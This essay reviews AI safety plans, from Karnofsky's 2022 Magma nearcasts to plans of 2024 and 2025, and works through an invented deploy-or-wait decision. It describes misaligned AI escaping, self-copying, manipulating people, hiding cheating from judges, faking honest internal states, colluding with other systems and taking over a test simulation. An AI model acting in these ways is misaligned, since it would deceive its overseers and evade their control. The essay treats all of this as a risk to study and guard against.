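# Whether AI safety plans of 2024 and 2025 still reason through a developer's decisions step by step

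## How the 2022 nearcasts walked through a developer's decisions

An AI safety plan sets out how the developers of advanced AI systems, and sometimes governments, should act to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. Companies, research groups and individual researchers have published such plans. Some state goals that a developer has to reach, and others are promises about what a developer will do if its systems become dangerous. In a few, the writer imagines one developer in one situation and works out, at each decision, what the company knows, what it could do and what it should do.

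In 2022, Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays that reasoned through the decisions of an imagined AI developer. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risks, among many other things. The essays concern transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Karnofsky was most concerned about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment in a weak system is a product defect, but a system that can do most of what human scientists and engineers do might pursue its unintended aims by taking control of the world's resources, and humans might never regain control.

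Karnofsky divided the subject into two problems. The alignment problem is the technical problem of how a company can build a powerful system that behaves as intended. The deployment problem is the strategic problem of when the company should build and release such a system, if it cannot be sure that the system is safe and does not know how close its rivals are to releasing their own. He gave each problem a long essay, and both essays follow the same fictional company.

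### Nearcasting

His method, which he called nearcasting, is to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. The word plays on "nowcasting". The news site FiveThirtyEight's "Now-Cast" estimated who would win an American election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the real date.

As a grant-maker, Karnofsky wanted an easier question because an action that helps under one theory of the future can do harm under another. For example, a foundation that helps a careful AI company move faster does good if the main danger is that a reckless company builds transformative AI first, but makes things worse if the main danger is the race itself. He found it hard to say anything firm about which theory to act on when transformative AI was an unknown number of decades away.

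A nearcast assumes a date for the technology's arrival and fixes most of the surrounding circumstances. One can then ask which actions look best, and afterwards how the answer changes if the technology comes later or works differently. Early arrival also leaves the least time to think once events begin, so Karnofsky expected advance thinking to be most valuable in that case. He added that people who repeat the exercise over the years can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from it, although he would not call this a good feedback loop.

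He conceded that people reason badly about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later on. He defended nearcasting on the grounds that some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, it is reasonable to predict that average global temperature will rise over the coming decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. The conclusions of a good nearcast depend on the more predictable features. Deciding which features those are takes judgment, and he claimed no special authority on it.

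### Magma's predicament

The fictional company is called Magma. Karnofsky took the name and many of his technical assumptions from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had analysed how present-day training methods could lead to an AI takeover. A plan published in 2025 also uses the name. Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI within a year. They would use human feedback on diverse tasks, a method in which a model does a very wide range of work, human judges approve or disapprove of the results, and training adjusts the model towards whatever earns approval. Magma has more than six months but less than two years to make its systems safer before there is much chance that somebody else deploys transformative AI.

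Magma's lead of six months to two years gives it time to be cautious and a reason to use that time well. If it had no lead, every month of caution would leave the decision to a competitor, whereas an unlimited lead would let it wait until it was sure.

Most other things stay as they were in 2022. Models still learn by trial and error, and researchers still cannot see much of what goes on inside them. AI has many commercial uses but cannot yet run scientific research by itself, and the world economy has not begun to grow at more than 30 percent a year, which would be very roughly ten times its present rate. Karnofsky pointed out that a world this ordinary and this close to transformative AI would have to change very abruptly, and he expected the real transition to be less sudden. He kept the abrupt version because it reduces the problem to a few large decisions, whereas in a gradual transition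 a company might be deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to ship a model slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than the last one. He thought it better to reason about the large decisions first and generalise afterwards. The drawback is that a real company may never face a moment like Magma's.

Training by human feedback can go wrong in a way that Magma would struggle to detect. Suppose a model cheats on a task, the judges notice and mark it down, and the cheating stops. The model may have learned not to cheat at all, or only not to cheat where judges can catch it. Its record of good behaviour would be the same in both cases until it had a chance to do something that no judge could undo.

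Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes Magma as steering between two risks. Action risk is the risk that a developer causes a catastrophe by building or deploying its own system. He thought a misaligned system might need little more than free access to the internet to do this. It could exploit security holes, copy itself until its copies rivalled the human population in number, and manipulate people into acting for it. Inaction risk is the risk that, if a developer holds back, a less careful one causes the catastrophe. For example, if Magma's leaders resolved never to build anything so dangerous, a less worried company might build the first transformative system.

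Magma's overall aim is therefore to lower the odds that others cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. Karnofsky argued that a powerful system that is also safe would be one of the best tools against inaction risk, so Magma has a reason to build as well as to wait. Such a system could find and patch the security holes that misaligned systems would need, speed up alignment research that Magma could then share with its competitors, and help governments check on one another's AI projects. In a shorter version for general readers, Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers every runner.

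### Before a safe transformative system exists

The deployment essay adds a second actor, IAIA, an imagined International AI Agency whose name is modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones. Karnofsky left its legal form open, so it could be a private nonprofit that companies admit voluntarily, an agency backed by a treaty, or something in between. He assumed that Magma and IAIA both do what is good for humanity and recognise this in each other. He called this setup relatively rosy and noted that with less trust, Magma might keep its distance from IAIA, or IAIA might act against Magma.

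At the start, nobody has a transformative system that is safe to use. Magma knows it is close, but it doesn't know whether the system it is about to build, or has built but is afraid to deploy, is aligned. IAIA would ideally know how close each major project is to something dangerous and what safety tests its developers run. Whether it can depends on its powers, and Karnofsky expected serious political and technical obstacles that he did not go into.

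Magma's main job in this period is to make its systems safe, but it has three others. It must protect itself against hackers who would steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and against its own models, which might try to escape. It should look for deals with other developers, from limited exchanges of information up to mergers. If competitors hold shares in Magma, they have less reason to race it, and Magma can spend more time on safety. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once one company had clearly pulled ahead; in 2022 his impression was that companies held wildly different views about which of them would matter. Magma should also produce what he called public goods, which other developers can use whether or not they like Magma. Examples include demonstrations that a model deceives its supervisors and methods for closing a security hole.

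IAIA can talk to companies and criticise them publicly. It can also endorse the careful ones, which would help them recruit and raise money, and might lead large suppliers of computing power to favour them. If it has legal backing, it can impose audits, penalties and closures.

Magma and IAIA both have to decide what information to share and with whom. Sharing evidence that a new model is dangerous warns other developers, but it also reveals how capable models have become, which may encourage reckless developers to push ahead. Karnofsky proposed sharing such evidence with cautious developers first and deciding case by case. He did not say how Magma or IAIA would determine which developers were cautious.

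This first phase ends when Magma becomes confident that one of its systems is both transformative and aligned. It ends early if IAIA suspects that a developer is about to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe. IAIA should then turn to the drastic measures described below without waiting for Magma to succeed.

### Once Magma has a safe system

Karnofsky disliked the phrase "solving the alignment problem" for the next stage. Magma has good grounds to trust particular systems in particular uses, but it will face the question of trust again with the next, stronger system. Magma now has a tool against inaction risk, while other developers may still be close to deploying misaligned AI.

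Magma should use its safe systems against that threat. It should sell products that find security flaws, or that do useful work across the economy so cheaply that a misaligned system would find it hard to earn money there. It should also have its models search the data they can access for signs of misaligned AI at work. Magma should keep improving its own systems, so that the most capable AI in the world remains AI that people have reason to trust. It can also ask the systems for strategic advice.

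Better technology makes stricter rules practical for IAIA. The agency could require any system above a certain capability to do at least as well in alignment tests as one trained with the best known methods, whoever developed them. Countries that refuse inspection might lose access to the safe systems and the products built on them.

The hope is that careful developers who deploy first can build a lead that sustains itself. Their systems would attract customers and money because people regard them as safe, then help build the next generation before anyone reckless catches up. Karnofsky named three ways this could fail. Alignment methods that worked on one generation may stop working on a stronger one. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times their resources. Or the dangerous developers may spend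 more and pull ahead.

Magma and IAIA would have to rely on their own monitoring to know which of these was happening. They would take stronger action if any of the three looked likely.

### Drastic measures and the last resort

The condition for drastic measures is the same before and after Magma has a safe system. Magma or IAIA must believe that the world has to suppress the deployment of dangerous AI everywhere, and that the milder measures cannot achieve this. IAIA would then recommend, or require if it had the authority, that governments stop dangerous development by whatever means they have, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. Karnofsky cited as precedents the suppression of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Magma could argue for the same course, but it would have less influence than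 an effective agency.

He saw that this could backfire, because a government that hears for the first time that AI is about to become decisive may decide to deploy the most advanced system it can before its rivals do. Whoever brings the warning therefore needs to have built relationships with key officials well before the emergency.

If advanced AI can develop new surveillance tools or weapons, governments could use these to enforce a ban. Ideally, Magma would have good reason to trust the AI systems behind them. Karnofsky could imagine circumstances in which Magma and IAIA should argue for deploying a system with a real risk of catastrophic misalignment, because others are about to deploy systems even more likely to cause a catastrophe. He called this a true last resort and added in a note that the bar should be high, since anyone in that position is liable to believe that the world is better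 off if they go first.

Nothing in the scenario triggers these measures automatically. In another note, Karnofsky said he generally pictured IAIA as a flexible agency, with no formal scheme under which a verifiable event X permits or requires it to take a pre-specified action Y. Its influence would be informal and would come from excellent staff, good arguments and a reputation that leads governments to follow its recommendations by default. Legislatures might pass laws in advance that let a government act quickly on a recommendation from IAIA, but IAIA would still use its judgment to decide when to make one. This differs from the commitments Karnofsky later promoted, which do take the X-then-Y form.

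### After the threat has fallen

The third phase begins when there is little risk, anywhere, that someone will deploy misaligned AI. By then the world may be hard to recognise after several generations of AI, and governments may have imposed severe controls. The remaining danger comes from people, because AI that faithfully does what its users want can help a government or faction seize and keep power.

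Karnofsky sketched two versions, neither in much detail. In one, several groups make credible attempts at permanent global dominance. Magma might then back the coalition it judged most beneficial and press it to govern well, while IAIA, if its mandate allowed, might try to broker an enforceable agreement dividing control of the world among different parties. In the other, the world still consists of powerful governments that mostly respect one another's borders, and AI developers concentrate on technology that expands what people can do. He offered no test for telling a beneficial coalition from a dangerous one, which is a large omission because a private company with the most powerful technology in existence would be making the choice.

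### How explicit the reasoning was

Karnofsky called his deployment analysis very high-level and abstract. He said it does not settle how Magma and IAIA should rank their possible activities, because the ranking depends too much on the details of the situation. He still thought it was more specific than earlier discussions, and he drew conclusions from it that others could dispute. One was that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, though he did not want anyone to push for an actual regulator in 2022. Another was that AI companies should already be building security far beyond commercial needs and setting up legal arrangements for sharing information with trusted competitors.

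The options come in a clear order. Ordinary measures are first, then government suppression if those fail, and a gamble on an unsafe system is last. Karnofsky stated what kind of belief should move Magma or IAIA from one step to the next, but not how strong the belief must be or what to do when two activities at the same step conflict. For example, after Magma has its first safe system, it should keep building stronger ones to stay ahead, but each of those brings new action risk. Karnofsky does not say in the deployment essay how large a lead would justify slowing down.

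Much of the alignment essay reads like a catalogue. Karnofsky described the properties Magma should want in its systems, such as honesty and a willingness to let humans correct them or switch them off. He then listed ways to give more accurate feedback, prepare a model for situations unlike its training, close security holes and test for trouble, with the drawbacks of each. He recommended trying for all of the properties, time and resources permitting, because he saw no path that would clearly produce any one of them. A company with a year to work could use the list to check that it had forgotten nothing, but not to decide how much time to give each item.

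In the passages on testing, though, findings do lead to choices. Karnofsky proposed that Magma sometimes spend a hundred times the usual effort examining a piece of AI-written code that its normal process has passed as safe. If the audit finds hidden misbehaviour, he thought Magma should probably conclude that its methods are not working as they should, look for fundamental improvements and warn other developers, rather than penalise the model and carry on training. A penalty removes the visible fault, but it may also teach the model to hide better, and Magma would then lose its best evidence that anything is wrong.

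He applied similar reasoning to the trade-off between using tools that read a model's internal state in training and using them only for checks. If Magma rewards a model for internal states that look honest, the model may learn to produce honest-looking states. If Magma keeps the tool out of training and uses it only for checks, the readings are more trustworthy. This advice would no longer hold if the model were so capable that it anticipated the check.

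In a third case, Magma places a model in a simulated environment that the model could take over. Magma commits to spend $10 million running the simulation and then to shut it down whatever happens. The model faces no penalty for taking over. If it wants control, it can take $10 million worth now or behave well in the hope that a later AI system will repay it. Karnofsky hoped that a misaligned model would take over the simulation and so give Magma a warning, but he acknowledged that it might behave well instead.

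The series never sets a threshold for acceptable risk. Karnofsky defined success as a system capable enough to help Magma and very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but he declined to put a figure on "very unlikely" because people differ enormously about the starting odds and about what odds would be good enough. He wanted a dedicated team inside Magma to keep a running estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but he did not specify how high it should be before Magma stopped. He gave no estimate of his own, saying only that he had little sympathy with anyone confident that the chance of an AI takeover in the scenario was below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

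To decide whether to deploy a risky system as a last resort, Magma would need to estimate the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, the chance that someone else's does if Magma waits, and the chance that someone else's does even after Magma has deployed. The third matters because deploying first would not eliminate the risk from other developers' systems. Karnofsky described this comparison in words but did not estimate any of the three chances.

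### Early replies

A reader commenting on the introductory post objected that the term "nearcasting" takes unearned credibility from its similarity to "nowcasting", which has a record of success and decent feedback that nearcasting lacks. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint about the name is sound, and Karnofsky had himself conceded that the feedback is weak, but the complaint doesn't affect the reasoning inside the scenario.

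Another reader wanted a closer look at the pressure to race, which the deployment essay largely takes for granted. The reader was not sure that AI companies would use great power differently from one another, or that they had thought much about it. Part of the pressure might then be psychological, and small incentives might relieve it. If so, developers create part of the inaction risk by believing in it, and Magma's deals with competitors deserve higher priority than Karnofsky gave them.

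*Response to Holden’s alignment plan*, from December 2022, makes a more sweeping criticism. It compares the tools in the alignment essay with those that people have used to build human institutions, and argues that few of these institutions have reduced existential risk rather than added to it. The comparison fits the essay's proposal for "checks and balances" particularly well. In this arrangement, AI systems with different abilities and incentives inspect one another's work. Karnofsky put much of his hope in it, though he treated collusion among the systems as a major open question.

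Two authors wrote a long reply that summarised and extended the alignment essay. They doubted that a small chance of being caught would do much to deter a deceptive model, and they were less hopeful than Karnofsky that humans could judge arguments between AI systems. They also questioned the scenario's assumption that Magma has between six months and two years. Magma might have longer if leading companies manage to cooperate, or less time if they compete and spy on one another, so the assumed range could be unlikely. One author gave Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe in this scenario and the other gave it 56 percent. Both expected that more thought might change their estimates a lot.

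They mainly added a decision that Karnofsky had not worked through, which was when the leading company should let a competitor go ahead. They argued that alignment depends partly on luck, because a company may bet on the wrong line of research. The company that spends the most on safety may therefore end up with the less safe system. Suppose firm 1 has a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned system and firm 2 has a 4 percent chance. Firm 1 then tests its finished system. If the test lowers firm 1's estimate that its system is aligned to below 4 percent in more than half of all cases, firm 1 will more likely than not prefer to let firm 2 go ahead. They concluded that leading companies should agree in advance to deploy the most aligned system, whoever built it.

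The example assumes its test result. Estimates after a test must average out to the estimate before it. If the firm's estimated chance of having an aligned system starts at 10 percent and falls to 2 percent in six cases out of ten, it must rise to 22 percent on average in the other four. A firm that yields to its rival after the bad results and deploys after the good ones raises the overall chance of an aligned system from 10 percent to 11.2 percent. This modest gain depends on an informative test and on the estimate of 4 percent for the rival being accurate.

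An appendix to the reply contains a fuller model, in which alignment is a matter of degree and the value of the future is the square of that degree. Firm 1's system falls somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. Firm 2 has put in three quarters as much effort, and its system falls between 0.25 and 1.25. The expected value of letting firm 2 deploy is the integral of x² from 0.25 to 1.25, or about 0.65. Before testing, the expected value for firm 1 is higher, at about 1.08. A test then narrows firm 1's range to 0.25 on either side of a new central estimate, and firm 1 should let firm 2 deploy if that estimate is below roughly 0.8. In the model, the probability of this is 30 percent.

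Their figure deserves little weight, because the model allows test results that place firm 1's system partly outside the range it started from. With the simplest consistent test of the same precision, firm 1 would learn only whether its system lies in the upper or lower half of the original range, and it would then yield half the time. Under either calculation, a clear leader has a substantial chance of learning that it should yield. Karnofsky's Magma tries to stay ahead throughout and never learns that it should yield.

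*The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk given in San Francisco in early 2023, reuses Magma and the nearcast and weighs inaction risk against "accident risk", its name for action risk. The speaker placed plans on a range from using no AI to using it without restraint, said that people could die at either extreme for different reasons, and explained which safety techniques a company somewhere in the middle would probably use. In a preface to the published version, the speaker regretted the talk's tone. The speaker put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10 to 20 percent if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and now thought it unacceptable for companies to impose that risk on the world. The speaker explained that such odds had come to feel low after long arguments with people who expected far worse.

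A company in the Magma scenario can easily make the mistake of measuring its own risk only against that of its rivals, which can justify almost any level of danger if the rivals look worse. The speaker corrected this by treating the plan as fit only for dire circumstances and saying that a developer in Magma's position should put much of its effort into finding an alternative to deployment. Careful coordination might aim for an overall takeover risk of about 1 percent, chiefly by going slower at the end, so that companies automate research over a decade instead of a single year.

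## What counts as step-by-step decision reasoning

Karnofsky's essays mix lists of good practices with passages that follow a decision through to a choice. To find out whether later writers still follow decisions through, one needs a definition of what that involves. The term here is a decision walk-through, and a text contains one if it sets out five things:

1. a named decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator
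2. what that decision-maker knows at the moment of choosing, including what it knows about its rivals
3. the options open to it
4. a comparison of the results to expect from each option
5. a choice, and what would change it

This test was made to compare AI safety plans with the 2022 essays and is not an established standard. It combines what Karnofsky did in his clearest passages with ideas from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make hard choices methodically. Ronald Howard coined the discipline's name in 1966, according to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*. In 1968, Howard Raiffa of Harvard described it as an approach that prescribes how someone facing a choice under uncertainty should choose, given their own judgments and preferences. A decision analyst is therefore supposed to produce advice about what to do.

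The first three elements resemble questions that analysts ask at the start of a job. French, Maule and Papamichail list many of these questions in *Decision Behaviour, Analysis and Support*, including who the decision-makers are, what they believe and know, how many options they have, and who has authority over the necessary resources. The last question matters for AI plans because a recommendation to "society" or "the field" doesn't assign the decision to anyone who can carry it out.

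The comparison does not need numbers. Karnofsky's advice against training a model with tools that read its internal state passes the test because he compares both uses of the tools, chooses one and says when that choice would no longer hold. He leaves out rivals, but this choice hardly depends on them. By contrast, his account of what Magma should do once it has a safe system does not pass, because he recommends several activities without ranking them.

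It is easy to leave out what would change the choice, but this is often the most useful part for a reader who disagrees with the estimates. Managers routinely have a way to find it: sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see whether the recommended option changes too. Coles and Rowley (1995), in *Revisiting decision trees*, pointed out that a manager can do this with a simple decision model in a spreadsheet.

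A walk-through also doesn't have to be long. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025) describes the analyst's task as building a "requisite" model, one that is sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. Depending on the decision, that may take a page of reasoning or more than a hundred. The test only establishes whether the reasoning is there for others to check, so a text can pass and still give bad advice because its estimates are wrong or its author has missed the best option.

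### An invented decision

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has finished a powerful AI system and must choose between deploying it now and spending six more months on safety work. Deploying now carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, which the safety work would reduce to 2 percent. A rival is working on a similar system, and if the rival deploys first, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Nothing that happens after the first deployment changes the risk.

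The developer does not know whether the rival will deploy during those six months, so let q be the probability that it will. A decision tree is a convenient way to set out a problem like this. John Magee recommended the technique to business executives in *Decision Trees for Decision Making* (1964), when it was still new to most of them, as a way to clarify the choices, risks and information needs in an investment. The tree starts with a fork for the decision, here "deploy" or "wait". A branch forks again wherever chance decides what happens next. Each final branch ends in a result, and the analyst works backwards from the results, averaging over the chance forks and picking the best option at each decision fork.

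The "deploy" branch ends at once, with a risk of 4 percent. The "wait" branch has a chance fork. With probability q the rival deploys first and the risk is 6 percent, and with probability 1 − q the developer finishes its work and the risk is 2 percent. The average risk of waiting, in percent, is

6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q.

Waiting and deploying now carry the same risk when 2 + 4q = 4, or q = 50 percent. If q is 20 percent, waiting carries a risk of 2.8 percent and the developer should wait. If q is 80 percent, waiting carries a risk of 5.2 percent and the developer should deploy now, even though six more months would halve the danger of its own system.

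The break-even point depends on the other estimates as well. If a is the risk of deploying now, b the risk after the safety work and r the risk if the rival goes first, the break-even value of q is (a − b) / (r − b). Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The rival's system carries a 10% risk | 25% |
| The safety work lowers the risk only to 3% | 33% |
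| Deploying now carries a 5% risk | 75% |
| The rival's system carries a 4% risk | 100% |

The last row shows that the decision depends heavily on how dangerous the developer thinks its rival is. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the developer's own system is today, waiting is never riskier than deploying, however likely the rival is to go first. Someone can therefore argue against an early deployment by disputing the estimate of the rival's risk, without disputing q.

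### What the example leaves out

The developer would not know any of these numbers well. Uncertainty about q alone does not change the calculation, because the risk of waiting rises linearly with q, so only the average value of q matters. A developer who thinks q is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent should act as if it were 50 percent, and would then be indifferent between the options, each of which carries a 4 percent risk. But if the developer could learn the correct figure from information about a rival's schedule before choosing, it would wait at 20 percent and deploy at 80 percent. Its average risk would then fall to 3.4 percent, even though no system had been made safer.

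Correlated errors cause more trouble. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be hurried or patient. A hurried rival has an 80 percent chance of deploying first, and its system carries an 8 percent risk. A patient rival has a 20 percent chance of deploying first, and its system carries a 4 percent risk. The averages are the same as before, 50 percent and 6 percent. But the average risk of waiting is now 4.6 percent, because the rival who is more likely to deploy first is also more dangerous. A developer who put the averages into the formula would think the options were equal.

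The developer is also likely to be biased towards going first, as Karnofsky warned. Commercial interest and pride also encourage it to underestimate its own risk and overestimate its rival's. For example, suppose q is 60 percent and the true risk of deploying now is 5 percent, but the developer estimates that risk at 4 percent. Waiting carries a risk of 4.4 percent, so the developer deploys when it should have waited. In this case an error of one percentage point reverses the choice, and nobody can currently measure such risks that precisely.

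A real developer can influence q, which the example treats as fixed. Suppose the rival sees the situation the same way, but considers itself the safer company. If each expects the other to deploy soon, each prefers a 4 percent risk to a 6 percent one, and both rush. If each expects the other to wait, both prefer to finish their safety work, and the risk falls to 2 percent. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. An agreement that both companies could verify might move them from rushing to waiting, so "negotiate first" belongs among the developer's options. If an agreement lowered q from 80 to 40 percent, waiting would carry a 3.6 percent risk and become the better choice. If it lowered q only to 60 percent, the developer should still deploy.

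People disagree about how far agreements could lower q. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky said he thought too many AI companies want to race, and he rejected the common view that they all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. If he is right, reassurance will not lower q much for the companies that want to race, and an agreement would need inspections or penalties that make racing unattractive.

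The example has two further simplifications that a real walk-through would have to deal with. The first deployment settles everything, whereas Karnofsky's Magma had to worry about other developers' systems even after deploying its own. Catastrophe is also the only result that counts, so the example leaves out the benefits of having the system six months earlier.

### A plan as a policy

In the invented decision, the developer should wait if q is below 50 percent and deploy if it is above. Decision theorists call such a rule a policy. A policy gives an action for every situation the developer might be in, based on what the developer knows at that point. A full plan would be a policy that covers all the decisions on the way to transformative AI.

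A policy can do better than any fixed course of action because it can respond to new information. To extend the example, suppose the safety work lowers the risk steadily, to 3 percent after three months. The rival has a 20 percent chance of deploying in those three months. If it hasn't, the developer then learns whether the rival will deploy in the next three, which has a 50 percent chance. Over the whole six months q is 60 percent, so committing to a six-month wait gives a risk of 4.4 percent. This is worse than deploying now, so a developer that considered only those two options would deploy immediately. Committing to a three-month wait gives 3.6 percent. The best policy is to wait three months, then deploy at once if the rival is about to deploy and finish the safety work if it is not, which gives 3.2 percent.

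Nobody can write out a full policy for a real AI company, because the number of situations grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a rival has a comparable model or whether the last safety test found deception, combine into 1,024 situations. Decision trees have the same problem, since each new uncertainty multiplies the branches. Planners can work through only a few important situations and have to hope that readers can extend the reasoning to others. This is a strong reason to publish the reasoning along with the recommendations. A developer that knows why it should wait in one situation can work out what to do when the situation changes, whereas the recommendation alone would give it no guidance.

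Flood and drought planners have faced this problem for longer. According to *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), a planner facing deep uncertainty should form a strategic vision of the future, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. The approach grew out of Dutch water management. In 2006 the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios, and officials had to update strategic plans built on the old ones. Researchers there wanted plans that depended less on any particular scenario. They first worked out the conditions under which a measure would stop meeting its objective, which they called an adaptation tipping point, and then used scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive.

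Their worked example is an invented river, the Waas, on which boats carry goods to a port. Low water has stopped the boats for an average of 29 days a year. The planners might set a target of about seven days a year and decide that a measure has failed if stoppages exceed the target several years running. They then map the measures that could follow one another, note which early choices would rule out later ones, and choose what to do first. They also choose signals to monitor, which have to come early enough to prepare the next measure before the current one fails and should avoid both missed warnings and false alarms. The best signal may be something other than the target. Very dry years are rare, for instance, so waiting for a run of them may reveal a trend too late.

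In the invented AI decision, q = 50 percent is the tipping point at which waiting stops being the better option. The developer cannot observe q directly, but it could watch for signs such as a rival buying large amounts of computing power or inviting outside testers. If the developer needs a month to prepare a deployment, it has to act on signs that appear at least a month before the tipping point. Adaptive planning is harder for AI than for rivers because the plan can change the conditions it depends on. A rival that learns which signs the developer is watching can hide or fake them, and a rival that learns about the developer's preparations may speed up its own.

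### How other kinds of plan differ

A goal list contains the results a developer wants but no rule for choosing between them. In the invented decision, it might include "make the system as safe as possible" and "stay ahead of less careful rivals". Both goals are sensible, but six more months of work helps the first and endangers the second. The developer needs to know how much of one to give up for the other, which the list doesn't include. Goal lists are still useful earlier, when a developer is deciding what to prepare and the goals do not yet compete.

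An if-then commitment fixes the policy at a few points in advance. The developer might promise, for example, to hold back any system that its tests show has more than a 3 percent risk. In the invented decision the risk is 4 percent, so the developer must wait, whatever the value of q. At q = 80 percent, though, waiting raises the risk from 4 to 5.2 percent. A developer might accept the higher risk because it knows that it will be tempted to exaggerate q when the time comes. The promise gives no guidance for a system that carries a 2.9 percent risk.

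A safety case supports one claim about one option, for example that deploying the system now carries a risk of no more than 4 percent. If the developer accepts any risk below 5 percent, it can deploy on the basis of a sound safety case. Yet at q = 20 percent, it could have lowered the risk to 2.8 percent by waiting. To discover this, it would have to assess waiting too and compare the results.

Forecasters estimate what will happen and leave the decision to others. A forecast that the rival has an 80 percent chance of deploying within six months provides a value for q. Two developers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently if one thinks the rival is reckless and the other thinks the rival is as careful as they are.

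These documents can each supply part of a walk-through. A company could take q from a forecast and the risks of its own system from safety cases, then compare its options in a short memo. So it would be unfair to fail a company because one of its documents lacks an element that another provides. But somebody still has to make the comparison, and a company can have all the parts without anybody having done so.

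### What published text cannot show

Companies do much of their reasoning in private. In 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a list of goals for AI developers. He wrote in the preface that medium- and long-term safety strategy is the subject of countless leadership discussions, internal documents and lunch-table conversations at the company. He called the piece a snapshot of where those conversations sometimes go, shared with permission. He also said that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

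A company may have compared its options even if its published plan doesn't include the comparison. It would have good reasons to keep the comparison private. Publishing its estimate of q would show rivals how much it knows about them, and publishing its break-even point would show them how to provoke it into deploying. Its lawyers might also object to a public statement that the company had knowingly accepted a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. The invented decision is easy to publish because it involves no real company, and Karnofsky could be frank about Magma for the same reason.

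Published reasoning can also mislead in the other direction. A company may publish a careful walk-through after deciding for other reasons, or its leadership may ignore one that an employee wrote. The five-element test therefore measures only how authors reason in public. Readers would like to know more about a company that might be a few months from a dangerous decision, but public reasoning still matters, because outsiders cannot correct a bad estimate of q or point out a missing option in an argument they have never seen.

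## Goal lists and repair loops in the plans of 2024 and 2025

Magma was fictional, but by 2024 people at real AI companies were publishing plans for much the same situation. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, posted on 3 September 2024, groups its goals by how capable a developer's models are. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked in *What’s the short timeline plan?* what a company should do if it expected AI to replace its top researchers by 2027. Later that year, Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, from Anthropic, proposed a way to catch and repair misaligned models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) set out Google DeepMind's research strategy. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.

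The table scores the four documents on the five elements of a decision walk-through. The scores cover only decisions about whether to deploy a powerful system or hold it back. "Partly" means the element appears only in places, or without something the decision depends on.

| Element | *The Checklist* | Hobbhahn | *Bumpers* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
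| What it knows, including about rivals | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Options | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Comparison of results | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Choice, and what would change it | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

### Goals by stage

Bowman started from premises close to Karnofsky's. He defined transformative AI as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He thought that such AI, if possible, would probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's. It could then speed up research so much that far stronger systems would follow within a few months or years.

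He divided the developer's work into three chapters according to what its best models can do. In the first, the models fall short of transformative AI, and the developer prepares. In the second, they can do the work of human experts without being dramatically better at it, and the developer uses them to speed up safety research. In the third, they are superhuman in most respects. The first chapter has nineteen goals, the second has six and the third has none.

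Some of the goals are technical, such as training models well enough that they do useful research "without anything going off the rails". The security goals are to protect early transformative AI against all but the most sophisticated state attackers and, by the end of the second chapter, to be able to keep those out too. Other goals depend on outsiders. Bowman thought the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not address directly was the shortage of widely trusted organisations able to judge a developer's safety claims. The list also covers forecasting, helping society withstand cyberattacks, and the welfare of AI systems that might have interests.

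Sorting goals by stage gives a developer deadlines, which Karnofsky's catalogue of alignment methods lacked. For example, Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels to grade the protections a model requires, and Bowman wanted strong tests for each level to be ready by the time models reached the level below.

### Where Bowman weighed a choice

Bowman wrote that keeping close to the frontier of AI development is "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He reasoned that a company without frontier models loses most of its opportunity to contribute. He did not weigh this against Karnofsky's worry that helping a careful company keep up may fuel the race, or say how far behind the company could safely fall.

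Bowman came closest to reasoning through a developer's decisions step by step when he discussed deployment. A developer could align an AI research assistant just well enough to use it in-house under heavy expert monitoring. Bowman thought this would put the company in "a very delicate situation", because it would want to release its systems fairly soon, both to spread the benefits and to survive as a business. He therefore wanted safety methods cheap enough for broad release.

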